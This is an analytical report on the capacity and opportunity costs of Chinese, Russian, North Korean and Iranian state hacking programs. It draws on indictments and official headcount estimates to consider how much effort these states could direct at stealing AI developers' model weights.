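# Capacity constraints and opportunity costs in state offensive cyber programs

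## What limits a state hacking program

A state's offensive cyber program consists of the agencies, units and contractors that break into foreign computer systems on its behalf to spy, steal, disrupt and prepare for war. Western security officials worry most about the programs of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Gabbard (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that all four would keep trying to enter American government and company networks to gather intelligence, to be able to disrupt them later and to make money.

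State hacking programs have limited capacity, even when a long list of victims makes them look limitless. Each operation occupies particular people for months or years, along with the software, rented servers and managers' attention they need, and most of these cannot be used against a second target at the same time. How tight the limit is matters most to targets whose value is rising, such as the companies that train the most capable AI models.

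### The agencies

China divides its state hacking among three organisations. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, handles counterintelligence at home and non-military intelligence abroad, and much of its known hacking runs through provincial departments. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police. In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice charged two MPS officers and eight employees of i-Soon, a private hacking company. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces, hacks for military intelligence and prepares attacks for wartime. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kozy (2022), a former FBI employee, described the PLA as the earliest and keenest Chinese user of hacking for espionage, and the MSS as the lead agency for economic espionage since about 2015.

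Russia also has three agencies that hack abroad. The GRU is the intelligence arm of the general staff, the SVR is the civilian foreign intelligence service, and the FSB is the domestic security service. North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency, directs most of the country's hacking, including cryptocurrency thefts. In Iran, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS), the civilian intelligence service, each run their own hackers.

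### One operation, from order to use

Outsiders rarely see a whole operation. The best-documented exception is a Chinese campaign against the makers of a jet engine, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment (Superseding)* (2018) describes almost day by day. An indictment gives only the prosecution's case, and the department states in its press release, *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, that the defendants are presumed innocent. In a related case, a court sentenced Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same provincial department of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) as the indicted intelligence officers, to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

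The work starts with tasking, in which a state customer tells a unit or contractor what to collect. China's national plans name the technologies that the country lacks. Officials turn these gaps into specific intelligence requirements, which Kozy thinks a defence-industry agency called SASTIND probably passes to the MSS and the PLA. In December 2009 a state-owned aircraft maker chose an engine for its new airliner from CFM, a joint venture of GE Aviation and the French firm Safran. Kozy believes that the state also ordered two of its own firms to build a comparable engine. The MSS department in Jiangsu province did the hacking.

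The next stage is target research. Staff have to find out which organisations hold the wanted data, who works there and what those people would open without suspicion. The two partners held secrets about the engine, as did parts makers in several American states, so the list of targets was long. The hackers registered web addresses resembling their victims', such as capstonetrubine.com for Capstone Turbine, a gas-turbine maker in Los Angeles. This stage can be slow desk work. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) describes an MSS officer in Hainan province who kept files of public documents on the leadership and funding of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, some of them in Chinese translation.

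The attackers in the engine case gained access, the first foothold inside a victim's systems, in several ways. At an Arizona parts maker, it took one deceptive email in May 2012. At the French manufacturer, it took an MSS officer about ten weeks to get malware onto a single laptop. The officer met an employee of the company's Suzhou office at a restaurant in mid-November 2013, asked him three times in December whether he had planted the malware, and waited until 25 January 2014 for a USB drive to infect the laptop.

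The valuable data is seldom where the hackers first get in, so they must then move through the network. At the Arizona company, they reached the server they wanted nine days after the email. At a technology company in San Diego, they got into about 40 computer systems in six weeks.

In December 2012 the team's leader, Liu Chunliang, explained to a colleague how to package the Arizona company's files so that nobody would notice them being stolen. Two months later a team member used Liu's password and method to compress confidential files on the company's own server. The team kept returning to that server for eleven months.

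At the same time, the group has to maintain the access it already has. Someone must register and pay for the web addresses the malware reports to, change them from time to time, and abandon them when they become dangerous. In February 2014, the French manufacturer's IT manager in Suzhou, whom the MSS had recruited, reported that investigators were asking about one of these addresses. A member of the group deleted it within hours.

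Last, analysts read, sort and translate what the hackers took and pass it to whoever asked for it. The public record is thinnest on this stage. In May 2018 a Chinese state-owned company ran the first test of an engine whose dimensions and turbofan blades resemble those of the CFM model. Kozy thinks it highly likely that the stolen data saved the engine's makers several years, though he concedes that nobody can call it a copy without seeing its specifications. He infers the benefit from resemblance and timing, which are weaker evidence than the server records behind the account of the break-ins.

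The U.S. Department of Justice named five hackers and two supervising officers in the main conspiracy, which lasted more than five years and affected at least thirteen companies. The real team was probably larger, because prosecutors can name only the people they have identified, but the case suggests that a small group kept to one set of related targets for years.

### Capacity, and what uses it up

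A program's capacity is the amount of hacking work of a given difficulty that it can do in a given time. The definition has to include difficulty because a team that can trick its way into dozens of small firms in a month may fail to break into one well-guarded company in a year.

Published figures usually count everyone in a program, including analysts, developers, managers and support staff, rather than only the operators, who carry out intrusions. The two numbers can differ widely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the MSS front company Hainan Xiandun used translators hired from a university's language school as well as hackers, while intelligence officers dealt with payroll problems, paid vacations and performance awards, and a computer science professor helped with benefits and recruitment. Another indictment describes APT31 as a group of dozens of people. The department counts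 intelligence officers, contractor hackers and support personnel among them but does not say how many did the hacking.

State hacking operations depend partly on support staff. Max Smeets, a scholar of military cyber forces, wrote in War on the Rocks that such a force needs people, exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and a workable organisation. He ranks people first, and includes linguists, analysts, strategists and lawyers among them. According to an American University review of his book, he does so because no operation can happen without talented people. His ranking is about general importance, so the input a particular program lacks at a given time may be a different one.

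A program's binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so that adding more of anything else changes nothing. In the Hainan case, that constraint may have been translation, which more hackers would not have eased. In January 2018 the hackers stole a Cambodian ministry's data on talks over the use of the Mekong River, and in the same month the group recruited Cambodian linguists to translate stolen files.

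Suppose a police squad has four detectives and two cars, and following one suspect takes two detectives and one car. The squad can follow two suspects at once, and hiring two more detectives wouldn't let it follow a third, because it would still have only two cars. When a third and more important suspect appears, it has to drop one of the first two, presumably the less promising one. The opportunity cost of following the new suspect is what the squad would have learned from the one it dropped. For a hacking program, the opportunity cost of an operation is the value of the best other operation it gives up by using its people or tools on this one, which can far exceed the salaries and server bills.

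A state's hacking program is less orderly than a single team. Kozy reports many cases in which several Chinese groups collected the same information from the same network at the same time, with different operators and tools. A program with that much duplication can free a team with almost no loss of intelligence by ending one of the duplicate operations. Kozy also says the MSS drew recruits away from the PLA with better pay, an easier hiring process and no military dormitories. Such recruiting enlarges the MSS but adds nobody to the Chinese state's total workforce. Some resources, unlike an operator's hours, can be used by several groups at once. In early 2021, several groups, some with suspected ties to the MSS and others to the PLA, used the same exploit against Microsoft's email servers.

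### When one target gains value

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model and are learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to produce it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, gives reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

As models grow more capable, an AI developer's weights become worth more to a foreign state, and the state has reason to try harder for them. Whether it can is a separate matter. Effort may meet a cap: it stops rising with the target's value because the program cannot supply more. This could happen if only a handful of operators are good enough for the job and all of them are already on it. Effort may instead rise by reallocation, when the program takes people or tools from other targets. Or it may rise by expansion, when the program hires, contracts or automates more.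 An observer who could see everything would tell them apart like this:

| Outcome | Effort against the AI developer | Effort against other targets | The program's total resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Stays level while the target's value rises | Stays level | Stay level |
| Reallocation | Rises | Falls: some operations shrink, end or never start | Stay level, with teams and tools reassigned |
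| Expansion | Rises | Holds up | Grow: more recruits, contracts or automated work |

Real observers see only the intrusions that somebody detected, so a quiet year may mean fewer attempts or better-hidden ones. In the engine case, the hackers managed malware at an Oregon supplier for about seven months before the company removed it. A cap is harder to confirm than reallocation or expansion, because a developer that sees no increase in attacks may be missing them. Reallocation means fewer attacks on other victims, who have no reason to report the drop. Expansion is easier to notice because recruitment drives, hacking competitions and contracts often leave public records.

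Whether a state's hacking effort is capped, reallocated or expanded affects what defences an AI developer must build, and by when. The developer has to decide which attackers to defend against, which RAND sorts into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable states' highest-priority operations. If effort is capped, the developer can plan for roughly the effort it faces today, even as its models improve. If states reallocate, it has to plan for the best teams they already employ, wherever those teams now work, because they could be redirected at short notice. Expansion probably takes longer and gives some warning, but it has no obvious limit beyond what the state will pay and whom it can recruit.

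The two Chinese cases give a rough idea of how quickly a hacking program can start work. The first alleged intrusion in the engine campaign came by 8 January 2010, within weeks of the choice of engine, and Kozy takes this as the start of an almost immediate response. But the victim, Capstone Turbine, did not make the engine's parts, and the earliest dated break-in at a company that did came more than two years later. In Hainan, the MSS set up its front company in June 2011, and the first malware installation for which the U.S. Department of Justice gives an exact date came fifteen months later, in September 2012. The MSS had been recruiting there through an older front company since 2009, so it was not starting from nothing. Two indictments are weak evidence for a general rule, and prosecutors choose events they can prove.

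A company also risks more by underestimating a state's ability to reallocate its hackers than by overestimating it. If the company prepares for reallocation and the state's capacity turns out to be capped, it has spent money and made its research slower and more awkward than necessary. If it counts on a cap and the state reassigns its best team to target the company, it may lose the model weights, and improving security later won't bring the stolen copy back.

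## How many people hack for China

The Chinese government does not publish the size of its hacking program. It denied having one for years, then indirectly admitted in March 2015 that it had offensive units, according to *Gasp! China admits to having cyber warriors* (Hackett, 2015). Outside figures range from tens of thousands of people to several hundred thousand. Most are counts of something other than staff who break into foreign networks, and two of the most detailed recent studies examine offices and units rather than people.

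### The 50-to-1 claim

The most quoted figure comes from Christopher Wray, then FBI director. In April 2023 he told a House subcommittee that if all the bureau's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them by at least 50 to 1 (Warminsky, *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*). A year later he repeated the ratio in nearly the same words and called China's hacking program bigger than those of every other major nation combined (Wray 2024, *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*).

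Wray did not give the two numbers behind the ratio in either statement. To estimate the number of Chinese hackers from it, one has to find the size of the FBI's cyber staff and multiply it by 50, and the result depends on who is counted as cyber staff.

The narrowest count includes only agents. Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, told Congress that the bureau had more than 800 cyber-trained agents in its field offices, according to The Cipher Brief's *Targeting FBI Budget Makes Us More Vulnerable on Cyber*. Fifty times 800 is 40,000. But Wray also included analysts. The FBI's *FY 2025 President’s Budget Request* (2024) lists 13,623 agents and 3,337 intelligence analysts across the whole bureau, or roughly one analyst for every four agents. If the ratio is the same among cyber staff, there are about 200 cyber analysts, which raises the Chinese total to 50,000.

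The widest count, which covers everyone assigned to cyber-related investigations, was 1,981 FBI employees in 2019, according to Route Fifty's *FBI's cyber challenge exceeds its bandwidth* (2019). That number probably includes professional staff, such as technicians and administrators, whom Wray left out. Agents and analysts hold about 46 percent of all FBI positions. If the same share applies to cyber staff, about 900 of the 1,981 were agents and analysts.

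| FBI staff counted | Number | Times 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-trained agents only | 800 | 40,000 |
| Agents and analysts, as a share of the 2019 total | about 900 | about 45,000 |
| Cyber-trained agents plus a proportionate number of analysts | about 1,000 | about 50,000 |
| All employees on cyber investigations in 2019 | 1,981 | about 99,000 |

The two middle rows fit Wray's wording best. They start from different numbers and give similar results, although both depend on the assumption that the FBI's cyber work has the same mix of staff as the whole bureau. Some of the 800 agents may also spend much of their time on other cases, since Vorndran was describing their training, not their assignments. Wray's phrase "cyber agents and intelligence analysts" could literally include all 3,337 analysts, which would push the result past 200,000. But he then called the group "FBI cyber personnel",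 so he probably meant only those who work on cyber cases.

The Record's *FBI adapting to 'growing' threat from Chinese cyber activity, senior official says* reported Wray's 2023 testimony as a comparison with only the FBI cyber personnel devoted to China, which would be a much weaker claim. If a quarter of 1,000 agents and analysts worked on China, a 50-to-1 ratio would imply 12,500 hackers instead of 50,000.

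Wray gave the ratio both times while asking Congress for money. In 2023 the FBI wanted 192 more cyber positions as part of a $63.4 million increase, according to Warminsky. In 2024 it asked for 12 positions and $7 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Keeping Our Country Safe* (2024). Right after giving the ratio in the 2024 statement, Wray reminded the committee that its appropriations would decide what the FBI could use against the Chinese threat. A director who is asking for staff has an incentive to define Chinese hackers broadly and his own people narrowly, though the ratio could still be accurate, and the FBI sees intelligence that outsiders do not. Wray also compared a whole country's program with part of one American agency, leaving out the military's Cyber Command, among others.

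In early 2013, China's government claimed that the United States had a "hacking unit" of 100,000, while the Pentagon was considering enlarging Cyber Command from 900 people to 4,900, according to Foreign Policy's *How many cyber troops does the U.S. have?* (2013).

The ratio would also rise if the FBI's cyber staff shrank while the number of Chinese hackers stayed the same. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 included a $545 million cut to the FBI, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Director Chafes at Budget Proposal*.

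### Figures that count something else

A second common estimate, credited to Foreign Policy in 2017, puts China's "hacker army" at 50,000 to 100,000 people. The magazine published the article in March 2010, and 2017 is probably when a web archive saved a copy. China Digital Times' *China's Hacker Army* (2010) quotes the passage with the numbers, which refer to the civilian members of a coalition led by a hacker known as SharpWinner, who had dropped out of public view in 2007. The Foreign Policy article argued against the idea of a centrally run army of professional hackers and blamed Western reporters for overlooking freelancers.

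The range is not independent support for Wray's figure, although multiplying FBI staff by 50 happens to give almost the same numbers. The range covers volunteers in the 2000s, while Wray's figure comes from an undisclosed official estimate of a state program some fifteen years later.

The Red Hacker Alliance, an informal online group of nationalist hackers, had more than 300,000 members in 2006, according to The Daily Signal, which calls them an army. Other accounts range from 80,000 members to 400,000. Such groups mattered mainly as a source of talent. Kozy dates extensive hiring of patriotic hackers by the PLA, the MSS and private firms to 2003. An estimate of the program's size should include the people hired then but not the rest of the membership.

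Taiwan's authorities have estimated that there are 20 to 40 million attempted cyberattacks from China every month, according to The Record. A single automated scan can produce thousands of attempts, so nobody can work out from that figure how many people are involved.

### The military

The PLA created its Cyberspace Force in April 2024, when it broke up an older organisation that combined space, cyber and electronic warfare. Costello (2025) pieced together the fullest public description, *The Cyberspace Force*, from thousands of recruitment notices, as well as procurement documents, academic research and news coverage. He gives no headcount and writes that specific numbers are hard to find.

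Costello can count the force's offices but not its people. The force has five technical reconnaissance bases, which collect and analyse intelligence from communications and other technical sources. Each base roughly matches one of the PLA's regional commands. Costello finds about seven offices under the eastern base, at least ten each under the southern and northern ones, at least eight under the western one and at least six units under the central one, or about 41 in total. Multiplying that total by a typical office size would give a false sense of precision, because outsiders don't know the typical size.

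Offensive hacking belongs to a separate organisation, the Cyberspace Operations Base, which brought together units from across the military. Many of its people do other work. Its electronic-warfare unit runs sites with 30-metre antennas for tracking satellites and preparing to jam them. One of the base's research units looks for software flaws and ways around security products, while another belongs to an institute best known for designing supercomputer chips. The base also handles psychological warfare. Counting everyone in the Cyberspace Force as a hacker would include all these people.

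Costello's account also shows why capacity can rise while headcount stays level. Until the PLA's reforms began around 2016, its departments, services and regions each found their own software flaws, built their own tools and bought their own infrastructure. He thinks sharing these across units has made each operation cheaper and more effective. He infers this from the new structure and from the greater discipline of PLA hacking over the past decade, because he has no accounts of what any operation cost.

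### The civilian ministries

No reliable public headcount exists for the MSS, the civilian intelligence service. Kozy describes a mix of in-house staff and contractors that developed because the ministry had little hacking skill of its own in the early 2000s. This mix makes the total hard to count, since a list of MSS employees would miss many of the people who hack for it. American court cases show the size of individual groups, such as the dozens of people in APT31, but not how many groups there are.

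A published figure for the internet staff of the MPS, the national police, has very little value. StrategyPage (2015) claims, without giving a source, that the ministry's part of a Chinese internet force, begun in the late 1990s, eventually grew to 40,000 people. The ministry also polices the internet inside China, so even an accurate count of its online staff would be little help in estimating how many attack foreign networks.

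### The cyber militias

Cyber militias are part-time units of civilians who work at universities, state-owned companies and private technology firms. They answer to both local governments and the PLA. *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (Green, 2025) examines 136 of these units. The militias mainly help defend critical networks, logistics and communications. They also train for attack, and Chinese military writers expect some units to support offensive operations in a war over Taiwan or a crisis in the South China Sea.

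Green's 136 units are a sample. Local military offices can set up or disband a unit with little notice, and their members change as employers change. The units are smaller than a battalion and vary widely in size. If each had between 10 and 100 people, roughly the sizes of a squad and a company, the sample would contain 1,360 to 13,600 people. Few of them would be breaking into foreign networks on an ordinary working day.

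Yet the militias add to the state's offensive capacity. Green argues that they take over routine defensive tasks, freeing the PLA's best operators for high-priority missions, and that in a crisis the PLA could call up people who already have the skills. Since 2018, the government has tightened recruitment quotas, held more regular joint exercises and offered tax breaks to attract leading security companies. Antiy Labs, one of these companies, operates the largest single militia unit. The same engineers protect Chinese customers in peacetime, so a long mobilisation would weaken China's own defence.

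### From headcount to operators

The number of operators in a program is its headcount multiplied by two shares. The first is the share of staff who work on hacking foreign targets, rather than on domestic surveillance, defence or other kinds of warfare. The second is the share of those staff who are operators, rather than developers, analysts, translators or managers.

The FBI arithmetic gives a headcount of about 40,000 to 100,000, with 50,000 as the middle value. Nobody has published the share that works on foreign hacking. A range of 25 to 75 percent allows for the satellite trackers, police and network defenders without assuming that they are the majority. The FBI's own staffing is a loose comparison for the share of operators. Agents hold 37 percent of all FBI positions but made up only 16 percent of the new cyber positions it sought in 2023. A range of 15 to 40 percent covers both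 figures, although an investigative agency may need a different mix of staff from a hacking unit.

| Case | Headcount | Share on foreign hacking | Operators among those | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 25% | 15% | 1,500 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 50% | 25% | 6,250 |
| High | 100,000 | 75% | 40% | 30,000 |

The high result is twenty times the low one. If only the share working on foreign hacking changes from the middle case, the result ranges from about 3,100 to 9,400, a factor of three. Changing only the share of operators gives a range of 3,750 to 10,000, and changing only the headcount gives 5,000 to 12,500. The foreign share therefore makes the most proportional difference, though not by much, and it also has the least evidence behind it.

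What Wray meant by "hackers" matters more than any of these. The table treats the word as covering everyone in the program. If he meant only people who carry out intrusions, no conversion is needed and the middle case rises from 6,250 to 50,000. He didn't define the word or say whether he included contractors or militia members.

The number of known hacking groups offers a rough check. Suppose that the dozens of people in APT31, including support staff, number about 50. A program of 50,000 would then fill 1,000 groups of that size, but public lists of Chinese groups contain only a few dozen names. Some names cover several teams, and other groups have surely escaped notice, but this probably doesn't account for such a large gap. The number of operators is therefore more likely to be in the thousands than the tens of thousands. This evidence is weak, because security firms name only the groups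 whose work they detect and can tell apart.

Even in the low case, China has enough operators for 300 teams of five, the number of hackers prosecutors named in the jet-engine case, or for 100 teams of 15. Most of these operators may lack the skill to attack a well-defended target. If something does limit Chinese effort against an AI developer, it is probably a shortage of exceptional operators, such as elite vulnerability researchers, or of something other than people, rather than a shortage of operators in general.

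### Where new recruits come from

China once relied heavily on patriotic volunteers and criminal hackers. Since 2015 it has tried to replace the criminal groups with professionals trained at home, according to *China's Cyber Operations* (Aitel, d'Antoine and colleagues, 2022), a study funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The government has an initiative to build what it calls World Class Cybersecurity Schools, of which there were 11. Two of them, Wuhan University and Huazhong University, jointly founded a National Cybersecurity School on a site that also houses two laboratories doing government work. Chinese universities teach students both to attack and to defend networks.

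The PLA and the MSS each have their own ties to universities. Aitel and colleagues count 118 defence laboratories of three types at civilian universities. Seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, supply graduates to the PLA, and the MSS runs two universities. Recruiters also look for talent among students who have not yet graduated. Kozy describes how the PLA worked with CETC, a state-owned electronics group, to hold hacking competitions at leading universities.

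The state can draw on a large pool of graduates, but the size of that pool doesn't show how fast the program is growing. Thousands of graduates from these universities join defence research organisations every year, according to Aitel and colleagues, but defence research covers far more than hacking. Some recruits only replace people who leave. A program of 50,000 that lost 5 percent of its staff each year would need 2,500 new people a year to stay the same size. To double in ten years, it would need about 6,000 in the first year and more in each year after that. Thousands of graduates a year could be enough to maintain the program or even to double it, depending on how many go into hacking and how many better-paying technology companies hire first.

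Costello calls the growth of China's technical intelligence and cyber forces over the past ten years remarkable, but his evidence is mostly about organisation and buildings. The construction dates he lists are for the electronic-warfare unit's five sites, four of which were built or begun in 2021 or later. These dates show the PLA investing in satellite tracking and jamming, but they are little help in estimating how many operators it has hired.

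New courses also take years to produce graduates, who then need experience before anyone trusts them with a difficult target. A state that wanted more hackers within months would have to find already skilled people in the militias, another agency or private companies.

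## How many people hack for Russia, North Korea and Iran

Of these three states, only North Korea has official headcounts covering several years, and most of them come from its enemy, South Korea. No comparable total is known for Russia or Iran. Outsiders rely instead on names in indictments and sanctions lists, a few leaks and some expert guesses, which show the size of particular teams better than the size of a whole program.

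### South Korea's count of the North

Kim Kwan-jin, then South Korea's defence minister, said in 2013 that the North had a cyberwarfare staff of 3,000. According to the Associated Press's *South Korea* (2015), the ministry doubled the figure to 6,000 in a January 2015 report that did not explain its method. *North Korea doubles cyber effort* (Arthur, 2015) quotes the ministry's term for these people, a "workforce for cyber warfare". Asia Economy's *Cyber Officers Disappearing Every Year... Commissioning Rate Declines Annually* gives a later figure of nearly 6,800.

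The current figure for North Korea is 8,400 hackers. South Korea's Cyber Operations Command gave it to a parliamentary audit in October 2024, and two lawmakers passed it on, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024). The Korea Herald's *Cyberattacks against S. Korean military top 18,000 last year* (2026) reports that military intelligence was still using the figure in July 2026.

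| Date | Figure | Who gave it | Reported in | Description of the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,000 | Defence minister | Associated Press | Cyberwarfare staff |
| January 2015 | 6,000 | Defence Ministry white paper | Arthur | Workforce for cyber warfare |
| After 2020 | Nearly 6,800 | Not named | Asia Economy | Cyber personnel in attack and support organisations |
| October 2024 | 8,400 | Cyber Operations Command | The Korea Times | Hackers |
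| July 2026 | About 8,400 | Military intelligence | The Korea Herald | Hackers, largely under the Reconnaissance General Bureau |

The South Korean ministry's estimate doubled between 2013 and 2015, then rose by 40 percent over nearly ten years, or about 3.5 percent a year. It seems unlikely that North Korea recruited 3,000 skilled people in those first two years. Mirim College, a military school, was producing about 100 hackers a year as of 2009, according to a US Army manual, *North Korean Tactics* (2020), cited in ZDNet's *US Army report says many North Korean hackers operate from abroad*. At that rate, the college would have supplied about 200 of the 3,000. Other schools train hackers too, but the ministry probably also began counting more kinds of staff, or found units it had missed.

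The latest rise has a similar problem. South Korea's military thinks the number grew by 20 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to Kim A-young of the broadcaster SBS, in *"김정은한테나 가!" 설전…북이 내세운 '양대 보검' 정체*. That implies an increase of 1,400 from about 7,000 people. In the same broadcast, Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, estimated that North Korea produces 100 top hackers a year, which would account for only 200 of the 1,400.

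Transfers may explain some of the rest. In 2024 North Korea dismantled its United Front Department, a party body for operations against the South. The department's hackers moved to the Reconnaissance General Bureau and the secret police, according to analysts cited in *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026). If South Korea counts mainly the bureau's people, this move would have raised its figure without adding to North Korea's total. *Beyond Lazarus* also reports that North Korea had twice as many operators in 2018 as in 2013, and links the increase to a new economic policy that Kim Jong-un announced in a speech in April 2018. But Seoul had published the doubled figure more than three years before that speech.

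South Korea's attack statistics are also a poor check on the estimate of North Korean staff. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Cyberattacks on Korea's military hit five-year high* (2026) reports that attempts against the South's military fell from 11,700 in 2021 to 9,115 in 2022, then rose to 18,951 in 2025. Attempts more than doubled in three years, while the staff estimate grew by a fifth. All but 159 of the 2025 attempts tried to get into military websites, and software can easily repeat such attempts. The counts also conflict. The Cyber Operations Command reported about 15,000 attempts for the first nine months of 2024, but the Defence Ministry later gave 14,419 for the whole year.

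The figure of 8,400 is best read as an order of magnitude. It stayed the same from 2024 to 2026 even though North Korea was expanding the bureau, so Seoul probably does not update it every year. Its origin is also uncertain. *North Korea's army of world-class hackers is secret weapon* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes it to the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's civilian spy agency, rather than the military. People also tend to cite the number when they want more staff, as with the FBI director's ratio for China. The lawmaker whose office released the July 2026 data was campaigning for better conditions for South Korea's cyber officers, 85 percent of whom had left after their compulsory seven years.

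### Who is in the 8,400

English-language reports describe the 8,400 people as hackers, but Kim A-young's Korean wording is closer to "cyber personnel, including hackers", inside and outside North Korea. Asia Economy breaks the earlier figure down into about 1,700 people in seven attack organisations and about 5,120 in 18 support organisations, so only about a quarter worked in attack units. If that share still holds, about 2,100 of the 8,400 work in such units. The number of operators may be lower, because some of those people will be managers and analysts.

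Kim Heung-kwang, a former computer science professor who trained hackers for North Korea before fleeing in 2004, told SBS that the country's hacking teams are organized like a beehive, with mathematicians and experts in international finance gathered around a few outstanding hackers. He left more than twenty years ago, so his account of present-day teams must be secondhand.

The US Army manual divides the same workforce differently, and its version includes people who don't hack at all. It puts Bureau 121, the main cyber unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, at more than 6,000 people, up from at least 1,000 "elite hackers" in 2010:

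- about 1,600 in Andariel, a group that explores enemy networks and looks for weaknesses
- about 1,700 in Bluenoroff, which steals money
- an unknown number in Lazarus, which carries out disruptive attacks
- 2,000 to 3,000 troops in a regiment that jams electronic equipment

The jamming troops alone would make up a third to a half of the 6,000. If there are 3,000 of them, the three parts of known size add up to 6,300, which leaves nobody for Lazarus unless the real total is well above 6,000. The Army did think the real total was much higher. Its figure of 6,000 is also the same as South Korea's from 2015, so the two estimates may not be independent.

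Differences in what people count could explain why other estimates are so far apart. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found published figures for North Koreans in roles that support cyber operations ranging from 1,800 in 2017 to 7,000 in 2019. The low figure is close to the number of staff in the attack organisations, and the high one is close to the number in the attack and support organisations combined. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's hacking empire is the product of decades of elite training* later gave both numbers as estimates for 2019, although the low one dates from 2017.

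South Korea has not made clear whether its count of 8,400 includes the North's overseas IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies and send their wages home. It probably leaves most of them out. Recorded Future and Clifford and colleagues both put these workers in the thousands and treat them separately from the hacking units. The two groups also seem to have had different employers. Before the pandemic, researchers at Google Cloud placed the IT workers under the ruling party and most of the hacking groups under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, where Seoul says most of the 8,400 work.

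The two workforces are not clearly separate, though. Clifford and colleagues found IT workers and hacking teams connecting to the internet through the same rented servers, and think some people may do both jobs. IT workers have also stolen cryptocurrency from their employers. If a large share of them could switch to hacking, the 8,400 figure would understate the number of people North Korea could use.

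### Picking hackers at eleven

North Korea chooses its future hackers as children. Kim Heung-kwang and two other defectors told Reuters that the authorities pick about 150 to 200 pupils each year, some only 11 or 12, to study computer science. The best go on to the country's top universities at 17, and after more screening a few join the military's cyber unit. Those who miss out work remotely, writing software for Western firms. Clifford and colleagues name the Kumsong middle schools in Pyongyang as one starting point, and describe colleges that give students about ten years of training by graduation. Families get extra rations and permission to move to the capital.

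If 100 top hackers a year finish this training and each works for 20 years, their number would level off at about 2,000. That is close to the 1,700 people in the attack organisations, but the match may be a coincidence, since nobody has published how long a hacker's career lasts or how many graduates go into other work.

North Korea keeps its hackers for as long as it wants them, and Kim Heung-kwang says it makes no difference whether the children want to be hackers. In South Korea, by contrast, only seven of the 24 graduates of its officer program took up a commission in 2025, mostly because private companies pay better. The North's hackers stay and gain experience that the South's officers take elsewhere. The North also lets a unit keep up to 30 percent of the proceeds of a theft, and successful hackers may get an apartment in Pyongyang.

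North Korea's schools limit how fast it can add elite hackers. Children picked in 2026 will reach a hacking unit in the mid-2030s, so the recruits for the next several years are already in school. To get many more top hackers sooner, Kim Jong-un would have to lower the standard, promote IT workers or move people from other tasks.

### New units since 2024

In late February 2025 Kim ordered the Reconnaissance General Bureau to improve its foreign intelligence work, and the bureau set up Research Center 227, according to TechRadar's *North Korea unveils new military unit targeting AI attacks*. The story comes from Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site that relies on sources inside the North. The centre reportedly works around the clock to support hacking groups overseas, and its tasks include finding ways past security systems, using AI to steal information and automating the collection and analysis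 of intelligence. It was to start with 90 specialists, according to Odessa Journal's *North Korea has strengthened its intelligence operations*, a weak source. Ninety people are about 1 percent of 8,400, so the centre matters more for the tools it might build than for its size.

North Korea enlarged and renamed the whole bureau in 2025, and on 9 July 2026 officials proposed strengthening it again, according to IntelliNews' *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025* (2026). The proposal covered military reconnaissance and intelligence gathering in general, of which hacking is only one part. In June 2026 the secret police became the National Intelligence Agency, a change that Clifford and colleagues take as a likely sign of more foreign work. They add that the regime constantly reorganises its agencies to keep them competing for Kim's favour. A renamed agency may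 therefore have gained new staff, taken staff from another agency, or done neither.

### Russia's officers, name by name

Official assessments of Russia usually describe the purpose of its hackers rather than their number. Japan's Ministry of Defense, for example, judges in *サイバー領域をめぐる動向* that Russia and China are strengthening their armed forces' ability to disrupt networked forces and destroy infrastructure. The closest figure to a national total comes from Zecurion, a Moscow security company, which told the newspaper Kommersant in January 2017 that Russia had about 1,000 cyber troops and spent $300 million a year on them. This figure is one company's guess and predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, to which Russia moved much of its hacking effort.

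The best evidence on individual units concerns the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice named GRU officers in four large hacking cases between 2018 and 2024.

| Indictment | Main subject | GRU officers named | Not named in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | The 2016 US election | 12: nine from Unit 26165, three from Unit 74455 | 12 |
| October 2018 | Anti-doping agencies and the chemical weapons watchdog | 7: five from Unit 26165, two others | 4 |
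| October 2020 | Ukraine's power grid, the NotPetya malware and the Winter Olympics | 6 from Unit 74455 | 5 |
| September 2024 | Data-wiping attacks on Ukraine | 5 from Unit 29155 | 5 |

The four cases name 26 different people, some of them more than once, for a total of 30 names. The cases also show how the units divide their work. In the July 2018 case, prosecutors described one department of Unit 26165 that sent deceptive emails and broke into networks, and another that developed malware. A supervisor in Unit 74455 managed the computer infrastructure. So the defendants include developers and commanders as well as operators.

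Counting how often the same names recur across cases gives a rough and possibly misleading estimate of a unit's size. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark and release some fish, then check how many in the next catch carry a mark. A smaller marked share implies a larger population. The July 2018 case named nine officers of Unit 26165, and the October case named five, three of whom were also among the nine. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives 9 × 5 ÷ 3 = 15 people.

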